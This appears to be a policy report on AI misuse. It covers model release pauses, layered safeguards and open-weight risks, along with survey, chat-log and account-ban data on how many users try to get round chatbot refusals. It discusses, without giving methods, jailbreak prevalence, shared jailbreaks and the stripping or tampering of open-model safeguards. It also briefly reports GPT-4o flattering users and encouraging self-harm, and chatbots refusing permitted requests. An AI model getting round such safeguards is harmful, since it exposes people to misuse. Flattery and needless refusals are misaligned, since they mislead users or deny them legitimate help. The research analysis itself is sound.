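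The essay, published on 30 November 2026, also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve the filters it calls misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CNN also described a pause on general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

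In the same essay, Anthropic announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, this delay did not affect the models already on sale. Only the pause on general release depended on the misuse filters.

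The model of evasion and harm helps explain why a company might keep selling its current AI models but hold back a stronger one. Filters that are adequate for the current models can be inadequate for the stronger one, even if they work just as well. Suppose the stronger one would let each person who gets past the filters do twice as much harm. If the same share of people got through, the harm they did would double. To keep it at the old level, the company would have to halve that share.

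Delaying a launch costs money, so the pause is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their filters matter, though not that the filters work. The pause also shows that Anthropic does not treat rules on users as sufficient for every model, since the public can't jailbreak an unreleased model.

OpenAI relies on several imperfect barriers at once. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls this "defense in depth" and describes a combination of training, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. If three barriers each miss 30% of harmful requests and fail independently, only 2.7% get past all three. In practice their failures are likely to overlap, because a request worded innocently enough to get past the model's training may get past the filter too. If all three always failed on the same requests, the second and third would add nothing and 30% would get through.

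### Whether friction stops only the harmless

Critics reply that this effort deters the wrong people. A bored teenager gives up, while a terrorist or a professional fraudster persists, so the company blocks many requests but prevents little harm. The simple model does not capture this problem because it treats everyone who wants a forbidden output as equally harmful.

Suppose instead that 990 casual users would each do one unit of harm and ten determined users would each do 100. A rule stops 70% of the casual users and none of the determined ones. The number of people who get what they want falls by 69%, but harm falls by only 35%. If the casual users would have done no harm, the rule prevents none. The shares in the model should therefore be shares of harm, not of people, and a provider's count of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much harm the rule prevented.

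The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the people who would do the most harm are also the most persistent and skilled. That is doubtful for impulsive abuse, such as making a fake nude of a classmate, which seriously harms the victim but may take the perpetrator very little effort. The Reddit user who asked for a fake bikini picture left the work to others, though someone did supply the picture.

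Clymer and colleagues' model also concerns people with bad intentions but little expertise, for whom added effort is most likely to make a difference. It is much less informative about a government weapons programme or a criminal gang that can hire specialists.

Large projects also expose people to repeated risk of detection. If each harmful request carries an independent 2% chance of a ban, someone who makes one request has a 98% chance of avoiding a ban, while someone who needs 100 requests has only a 13% chance of making them all without one. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who finds a technique that the filters never notice, and a banned user may come back under another name. Still, a rule that does almost nothing to prevent a single forbidden answer can be a real obstacle to a project that takes months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make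 for threats where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

When harmless users share jailbreaks, malicious novices can use them too. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A company that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would have stayed below the limit. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", so the three months is not a forecast. But the simulation shows why the speed of repair can matter as much as the strength of the original filter.

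Field evidence could settle more of this than further modelling. When a provider tightens a filter, it could follow the accounts that had been making clearly malicious requests and see how many stop, how many keep trying and how many get through. But users who stop may have given up or moved to another model, and the provider would struggle to tell which. A determined person can download an uncensored model instead, so a rule on a hosted model helps against them only to the extent that the hosted model is more capable.

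## The case that rules should target the release of models

No rule on Claude or ChatGPT can stop someone who has an equally capable model at home. Some people therefore think the most important safety decisions are what a company trains a model on, whether it publishes the model's weights, and whether websites host copies. If they are right, users' compliance with usage policies matters less for preventing the worst harms.

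Publishing a model is also very hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing a model, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can switch off any filter that came with them.

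### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Removing a model's refusals reveals little about how to make a virus more dangerous if the model never learned how to do it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they first removed from the training data the roughly 8% of documents that contained several terms associated with biological threats. Those models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

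The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Methods that try to suppress knowledge a model has already learned usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining.

Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, and the effect was weaker in smaller models. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and neither study tested real weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues also note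 that OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

Filtering would mainly hinder people who lack specialised knowledge and need a model to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering does less to stop someone who already has the right scientific papers. It is also harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It does little to prevent fraud or abuse, since writing a scam email takes no specialised knowledge.

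The model would also be less useful to honest biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could keep the missing material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model has no way to check who is using it.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

A second proposal is to train models so that their refusals survive tampering. This would help with a wider range of harms than filtering, including those that need no special knowledge, but so far it doesn't work well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability.

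Published defences against hostile retraining are often weaker than they look. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of such retraining, but independent testers defeat the best of them in several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good training data could be the real obstacle for attackers. The fairly harmless dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

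Safeguards that only slow people down are also less useful on an open-weight model than on a hosted one, where each user has to get past refusals individually. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone. To prevent harm, the safeguards would have to stop the most capable person willing to publish such a copy, or at least delay that person for a long time.

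### Testing models before release

Since developers can't count on safeguards surviving, they can test what a model would do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" risk.

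OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of its tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Comparing a model with those already available is a reasonable way to judge a single release, since withholding it achieves little if an equivalent exists. But if each developer went slightly beyond the last, open models could eventually become dangerous without any single release looking like a significant advance. A fixed limit would prevent this if all developers observed it.

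Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making release depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria", with several levels of access between fully closed and fully open. A developer might first offer a model on its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. This is the only proposal that could keep a dangerous model out of the public's hands altogether.

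US policy has so far concentrated on hosted models. On 4 August 2026 the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing before release that excluded American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials could add them later if their abilities advance enough. The argument for starting with hosted models is that the strongest of them show new dangers first, but hosted models are also the ones that companies can still withdraw.

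### Duties on sites that host models

Most people who want an altered model get it from a public site such as Hugging Face, which lists thousands of them. Requiring such sites to remove the worst ones would mainly affect casual users, who may not look elsewhere. This requirement is easiest to justify for models with no legitimate purpose. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

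General-purpose models without refusals are a harder case because security researchers and police have lawful uses for them. Hosts can also struggle to identify and remove models that violate their existing policies, according to Casper and colleagues, who recommend research on tools that could trace an altered copy to its original model.

Removing altered models from such sites also leaves existing copies in place, and people can host them elsewhere. WYSU reports that Weidmann, the developer who objects to big companies deciding what is acceptable, is already working to keep refusal-stripping software available if the sites take altered models down. It is unclear how much harm removals would prevent.

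### The case for open release

Restricting release would also sacrifice the benefits of outside research, because researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that a hosted one doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available. Hossain and colleagues could not have run their tampering tests without open weights.

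Open models also let people keep their data to themselves. A law firm can run one on its own computers without sending clients' documents to another company. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of Ergo, released on 1 December, partly because customers wanted this kind of control.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for open models on the grounds of competition and independence. In September, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla advocates open software, but it concedes that developers get open models into production less often than closed ones.

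Weidmann raises the most far-reaching objection, that only the powerful would have unrestricted models. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban on open release. It is weaker against a delay for testing, and weaker still against removing knowledge of biological weapons from models, since hardly anyone needs that knowledge in order to hold the powerful to account.

Many of the benefits of open models also don't depend on the most capable ones. A cassava model small enough for a phone would pass any sensible safety test. Research on advanced systems and competition with the leading companies do require open models near the frontier, so strict release rules would put those benefits at risk.

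### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

The best open-weight models are between three and ten months behind the best hosted ones, depending on how researchers measure the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index on 3 December. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A hosted model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only models the public can use, and companies may have stronger ones in private.

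Other measures show longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to tests they can see, which would make private tests the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

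Amazon's results for Ergo show how much the choice of test matters. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | GPT-6 Astra (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a programming test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private work tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The open models win on DeepSWE but are far behind on the other two tests. Someone who leaves Claude or ChatGPT for an open model loses nothing if they want help with routine programming, but may lose a lot if they are attempting difficult scientific work.

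The gap is wider for people who run models at home, because the strongest open models need expensive hardware. Mozilla found that the best model to fit on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best to fit on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

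Defenders of rules on hosted models also point out that most ordinary users stay with well-known hosted chatbots. Developers use open-weight models more. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. But those requests went to company servers, so they are not evidence of widespread ungoverned use. Rules on hosting companies can therefore cover some of what release rules miss.

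Seven of those eight models were Chinese. If the United States alone restricted open releases, the strongest open model would still be available, because it comes from China. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite opposition from Nvidia and other technology companies. Mozilla says Washington then decided against the ban. By November, officials were discussing a milder plan that would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure might influence which model a bank chooses but would hardly affect criminals' choices.

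### Why the kind of harm matters

The gap between open and hosted models no longer matters for some harms, such as fake nudes and scam messages, because open models have been good enough to produce them for years. A rule on new releases wouldn't remove the models people already have. Restrictions on hosted models can still stop impulsive users who won't bother to find an alternative.

The case for release rules is strongest where a model becomes dangerous once it passes a certain level of ability, as with biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Eleven months later, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4. A general score is a poor measure of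 help with weapons, so the two models may differ a good deal in that respect. But if they are comparable, restrictions on hosted models kept that level of help away from the public for less than a year. That delay is useful only if governments and companies use it to develop better vaccines or to screen orders for dangerous DNA.

Safeguards on hosted models still catch some people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The scientists were using a hosted model even though capable open ones were available. Anthropic could not have detected anyone who had chosen an open model instead.

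In cybersecurity, the lead that hosted models have over open-weight models determines the length of the "defender's window" that OpenAI describes. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the strongest hosted models may keep an advantage over attackers using open-weight ones. If repairs take five months, a lead of six or seven months would give defenders enough time to finish them, but a lead of three months would not.

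Some attacks leave defenders much less time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An open model can already do this, so neither stricter rules on Claude nor a ban on future releases would prevent such attacks. To prevent them, software companies would have to deliver their fixes faster.

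## How many users try to get round AI restrictions

By mid-2024, about a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK had tried to get something that a chatbot had refused them. This is the best available estimate of how common evasion is, though it is more than two years old and includes some people who broke no content rule. Other figures are very different but don't necessarily conflict with it, because they count conversations or accounts instead of people. Researchers class about 5% of the conversations in large public collections of chatbot conversations as containing forbidden material or a jailbreak attempt. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months.

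### The UK survey of 2024

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a survey that Grosse and Ebert ran in June and July 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first asked 3,270 adults, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, how often they used chatbots. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used one at least weekly, and 1,043 of those completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert excluded 137 who failed a quality check, answered too fast or said they did not use chatbots after all. Of the remaining 906, 93% used ChatGPT.

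The paper reports responses from 834 participants on whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Of these, 483 had never been refused, 186 had been refused once and 165 several times. Among those who had been refused, 231 had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused, 114 of them once and 117 several times, and 107 had never tried.

The 231 are 25.5% of all 906 participants and 27.7% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals. The paper uses both denominators, so the share appears as "a fourth" in the abstract and 28% in the main text. "Nearly a third" also appears in the discussion, but neither calculation supports it.

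Among the 351 people who had met a refusal, 66% had tried to get past one. Someone who accepted nine refusals and tried to get past the tenth would be included, so the figure doesn't show what share of refusals users contest. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether the attempts worked, so the 66% can't be used for e in the model of evasion and harm, where e includes only people who get what they want.

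If 35.7% of UK adults used chatbots weekly and 25.5% of those users had tried to get past a refusal, then about 9% of UK adults, or roughly five million people, had tried. With the smaller denominator, the result is closer to 10%. Both figures exclude people who used chatbots less than once a week.

### Why they tried

Participants could give several motives. Of the 231 participants, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities or limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted information. Some gave two of these motives, and 38 gave all three.

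Nearly half, 111 people, did not say they wanted information. Many of them may have cared more about whether they could get past the refusal than about what it withheld. But "information" doesn't cover everything people want from a chatbot, and someone who wanted a story or a picture may have ticked "entertainment" instead.

Two participants wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with AI help and wanted a gory scene. The other thought the chatbot had misunderstood the request and said, "I was doing nothing wrong". Neither seems to have wanted anything dangerous, and in both cases the chatbot may have refused something its provider's policy allowed.

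Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get round AI restrictions (32% compared with 16%). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert combined gender, age, skill and other traits in one statistical model, the model did not reliably predict who had tried.

### What the survey catches and misses

Grosse and Ebert call all 231 people jailbreakers because they count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits as jailbreaking. They did not record what the participants had asked for, so a person who asked for a bomb recipe and a person who reworded a question about medication after a false refusal would have given the same answer. If half of the 231 had wanted only things the policy allowed, the share of regular users who had sought forbidden content after a refusal would fall to about 13%.

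Some of the reported "refusals" may have been technical problems. When asked how they had noticed a refusal, 47 people said the chatbot had shown an error. Another 25 wrote that it had said it could not do the task or give the reply, which might reflect a technical limit rather than a rule. Early testers of the questionnaire had found the jailbreaking questions unclear, and Grosse and Ebert improved the wording before the survey began.

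The survey also misses some evaders. Only people who had been refused could report an attempt, so it left out anyone who had opened with a jailbreak copied from Reddit and never been refused. It doesn't cover children, or people who broke an employer's or a journal's rules with requests that the chatbot answered. Some participants may have hidden what they did, although the survey was anonymous. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about embarrassing behaviour indirectly, but Grosse and Ebert asked directly.

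These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. A quarter is a reasonable estimate of the share of regular users who had pushed back against a refusal, but it is probably too high for the share who had knowingly sought something forbidden after one.

More recent surveys have covered other topics. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reported in June that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covered a report in November that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots. Neither article covers attempts to get round restrictions, so neither updates the British figure.

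The share could have risen or fallen since 2024. The Future of Free Speech found that chatbots now refuse fewer lawful but controversial requests, so people have fewer refusals to try to get round, but they have also had two more years in which to meet one. If a quarter of American users had tried, that would be one American adult in eight, but this estimate applies a British figure for weekly users to Americans, some of whom may use chatbots only occasionally.

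### Forbidden requests in conversation logs

Chat logs show what people typed, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memory or honesty. But providers keep most of their logs private, and the big public collections come largely from free websites that researchers set up.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations that visitors to their site had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could use the site without paying or registering, and could compare two models side by side. An OpenAI filter scored each message for several kinds of content, including sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, and flagged it if any score was high enough. At least one message was flagged in 54,427 of the conversations, or 5.4%. Sexual content appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations and harassment in 39%, with some overlap.

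A flag doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, and the filter may miss a politely worded request for malware because it fits none of those categories. The 5.4% also includes conversations flagged only for the model's reply.

Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" if the filter flagged anything the user wrote, whether or not the user tried a trick or the model refused. By this measure, attempts made up 2% of conversations with GPT-3.5, 5% with GPT-4 and 23% with Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. Vicuna had no safety training, so its users had few safeguards to break. People with sexual requests may have chosen Vicuna because it would answer them, or a few heavy users may have produced most of its flagged conversations.

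The filter also missed many harmful messages. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 110 difficult messages, most of them harmful, that an earlier version had failed to flag. The updated filter scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on the same task.

A second large collection, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), shows that the share of messages flagged depends heavily on the filter. The researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models for about a year from April 2023 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.1% of users' messages, and another filter, Detoxify, flagged 8.1%. At least one flagged 10.5%, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so each filter had missed many. Of the user messages OpenAI's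 filter flagged, 89% were sexual.

Researchers also choose the cutoff score. Zhao and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 on Detoxify's scale. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) used 0.5 in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including the two above. They classed 110,229 conversations, or 5%, as jailbreak attempts because something the user wrote scored above 0.5. In a third of these, the model's reply also scored above 0.5.

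Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored users' intent because it is hard to measure in logs. An insult can therefore count as an attempted jailbreak if it scores high enough, even when the user asked for nothing. Since many people apparently swear at their chatbots, this could be a sizeable source of error.

Creo and colleagues also found that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly level over time, while the toxicity of the models' replies dropped in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models. People seem to have kept making toxic requests at much the same rate after the models became less likely to comply.

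### Who ends up in the logs

None of these collections is a fair sample of chatbot users. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's filter over several of them, the share of user messages it flagged varied nearly fortyfold:

| Collection | How researchers got the conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free, anonymous access in return for consent to publish | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free website for trying out and comparing models | 3.08% |
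| Open Assistant | Volunteers contributed them | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | Users chose to share their own ChatGPT conversations | 0.16% |

People presumably ask for different things when they are anonymous than when they plan to show others the result. WildChat's users didn't need an account, so they didn't risk losing one. About 30% of their internet addresses were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Some people probably came to the site because they couldn't use the official service, so they were already getting round an access rule.

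The LMSYS site attracted people who wanted to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the site's conversations as evaluation sessions that tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages that may have been automated. Creo and colleagues' pool includes about 78,000 conversations from the DEF CON hacking conference, where organisers had invited people to attack the models, so those people were not evading a rule.

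Newer logs have similar problems. *ShareChat* (2025) compares conversations with five chatbots. Claude's had the highest average toxicity score, at 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for ChatGPT's and 0.009 for Perplexity's, the lowest. The score measures toxic language without considering each provider's policy, so these figures don't show that Claude's users break more rules.

### Why rates per person and per conversation differ

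The share of conversations that include an attempt to get round a refusal isn't enough to work out how many users try. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and 300 of those 100,000 conversations (0.3%) include an attempt. The share of users who tried is 30% if 300 people made one attempt each, but only 1% if ten people made 30 each.

A small group of users did much of the recognisable jailbreaking in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues searched for the seven most common ready-made jailbreak prompts and found 9,845 uses by at most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the 204,736 IP addresses the researchers counted as users. The most common prompt came from only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each on average.

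A single person can noticeably affect a count of conversations. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) found 728 WildChat conversations about fish dying from farts, and judged that they probably all came from one user. Counting conversations would give this person as much weight as 728 people who each had one conversation.

The length of time also matters. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had *ever* tried, which covers everything they had done with a chatbot up to that day. WildChat and LMSYS contain only about five conversations per internet address. If someone has a chance q of making an attempt in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in n conversations is

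1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each conversation has a 0.3% chance of including an attempt to get round restrictions, the chance that a user has tried at least once is 1.5% after five conversations and 26% after 100. The same behaviour can therefore look rare in a short log and common in a survey. The share of people who have ever tried will also tend to rise as they have more conversations with chatbots, even if their behaviour doesn't change.

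The main estimates differ in what they count as well as in the unit:

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 25.5% of weekly users | Ever tried to get something a chatbot had refused |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10.5% of user messages | Flagged by at least one of two programs |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5.4% of conversations | Any message flagged, including the model's |
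| Creo and colleagues | 5.0% of conversations | A user message scored above 0.5 for toxicity |
| Zhao and colleagues | At most 0.6% of internet addresses | Sent one of seven well-known jailbreak prompts |

Only the survey and the search for known prompts come close to measuring evasion. The survey overcounts because it includes harmless requests, while the search misses everyone who simply reworded a question. The survey is the better starting point for estimating how many people evade AI rules. The logs are more useful for showing what people ask for, which in 2023 and 2024 was mostly sex.

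### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published figures on its bans for every half-year since late 2024, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages in the table are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
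| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but rule-breaking may not have risen as much. The number of bans also depends on which rules Anthropic enforces, how many accounts each offender opens and how much rule-breaking the company detects.

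Many bans may have nothing to do with harmful content. Anthropic's figures for early 2025 linked bans only to breaches of its usage policy, but from the following period they also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. The total can therefore include a person who uses Claude for homework in an unsupported country as well as someone who writes malware. But this change of wording can't explain the jump in 2026, because the same wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025.

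One offender can also receive many bans, especially a reseller or a company copying Claude's abilities. Such an operation may use automated tools to run thousands of accounts. If 20 of them each lost 100,000 accounts, that would make two million bans. Anthropic's totals don't separate these operations from individual users.

The most serious cases are probably a tiny part of a total in the millions, because teams investigate them one by one. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises a report on misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

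Ban figures also leave out people whom Anthropic doesn't catch, such as users who reword a request well enough to get it past both Claude and the classifiers that monitor for breaches. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that these classifiers are Claude models instructed or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor a conversation at once. If Anthropic adds a classifier or makes one more sensitive, bans can rise even if users behave as before.

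Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how detection methods affect the count. The company sends these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that collects them from technology companies. In early 2025, Anthropic found such material by comparing uploads with known images. It now also uses a classifier to detect uncatalogued images, which led to 2,018 of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Without the classifier, Anthropic might have missed those cases.

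### What the appeals add

The appeal rate hardly changed, going from 3.6 to 3.5 appeals per 100 bans. It should have dropped more if most of the new bans in 2026 had fallen on throwaway accounts that nobody cared about, so perhaps ordinary users made up about the same share of banned accounts as before. This is weak evidence, because people who run large numbers of accounts can also appeal, and might do so automatically.

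The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If 11% of all the bans had been mistaken, 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. The true figure is probably lower, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But it is probably higher than 42,000, because some of them will not bother, especially if they can open another account or switch to ChatGPT. The count of bans therefore includes some people who broke no rules, while it leaves out evaders who were never detected.

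### Figures from OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable total. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child safety but not for banned accounts or appeals. Its threat reports describe particular operations instead. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China.

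The child-safety figures are the most comparable between the two companies. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic, though differences in size and detection could explain the whole gap. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in April, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme. That is about one report for every 7,000 weekly users, but one user can generate several reports, so the ratio doesn't show what share of users offend.

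European law requires OpenAI to report its moderation decisions, but those figures don't count people either. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, such as removing the content and closing the account. The company also records warnings as suspensions. Counting every "suspension" as a banned user would therefore badly overstate the number of users banned. OpenAI also cautions that the data may not be comparable with those of other services.

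A count of bans would instead be too low, because OpenAI doesn't ban everyone it catches. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it considers how serious a breach is and whether the user has done it before, and it may issue only a warning. Most of the people in the British survey, who had pushed back against a refusal once or a few times, would probably not have been counted.

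OpenAI has also suspended accounts by mistake. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's forum, a support reply mentions a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026 and a broader fix afterward. A count of accounts suspended that month could include many users who had done nothing wrong.

### Rule-breakers' share of revenue

Anthropic has also estimated that customers who break its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

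This measures customers' spending, so one large reseller can outweigh thousands of individual subscribers. It appears to include everything these customers paid, not only what they paid for forbidden uses. It leaves out people who use Claude for free, however often they try to get round its refusals.

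## Breaches of AI rules at work, in education and in peer review

Employers, schools and scientific conferences can find out who breaks their AI rules more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can with their own usage policies. They know the names of the people their rules cover, see the work those people submit, and can sometimes test it for signs of AI use. Their rules also tend to forbid help that chatbots readily give, so breaches show how people treat a rule when the chatbot doesn't refuse to help them break it.

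### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of whom had jobs, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the study. Questions about breaches began "At your work, how often have you…" and named a behaviour, such as "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". People could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often.

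About 44% of employees who used AI at work had violated a policy at least once, including 13% who had done so only rarely. Nearly half had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. Since 27% of employees never used AI at work, the 44% amounts to roughly a third of all employees.

A larger share, 57%, had hidden their use of AI. That figure combines two questions, one about whether people avoided telling others they had used AI and one about whether they presented AI-generated content as their own. Neither act necessarily breaks a rule. Someone who sends a client a chatbot-drafted email without mentioning the chatbot has arguably done both, even if their employer encourages AI use. The 57% is therefore a poor measure of noncompliance, but it helps explain why managers find noncompliance hard to see.

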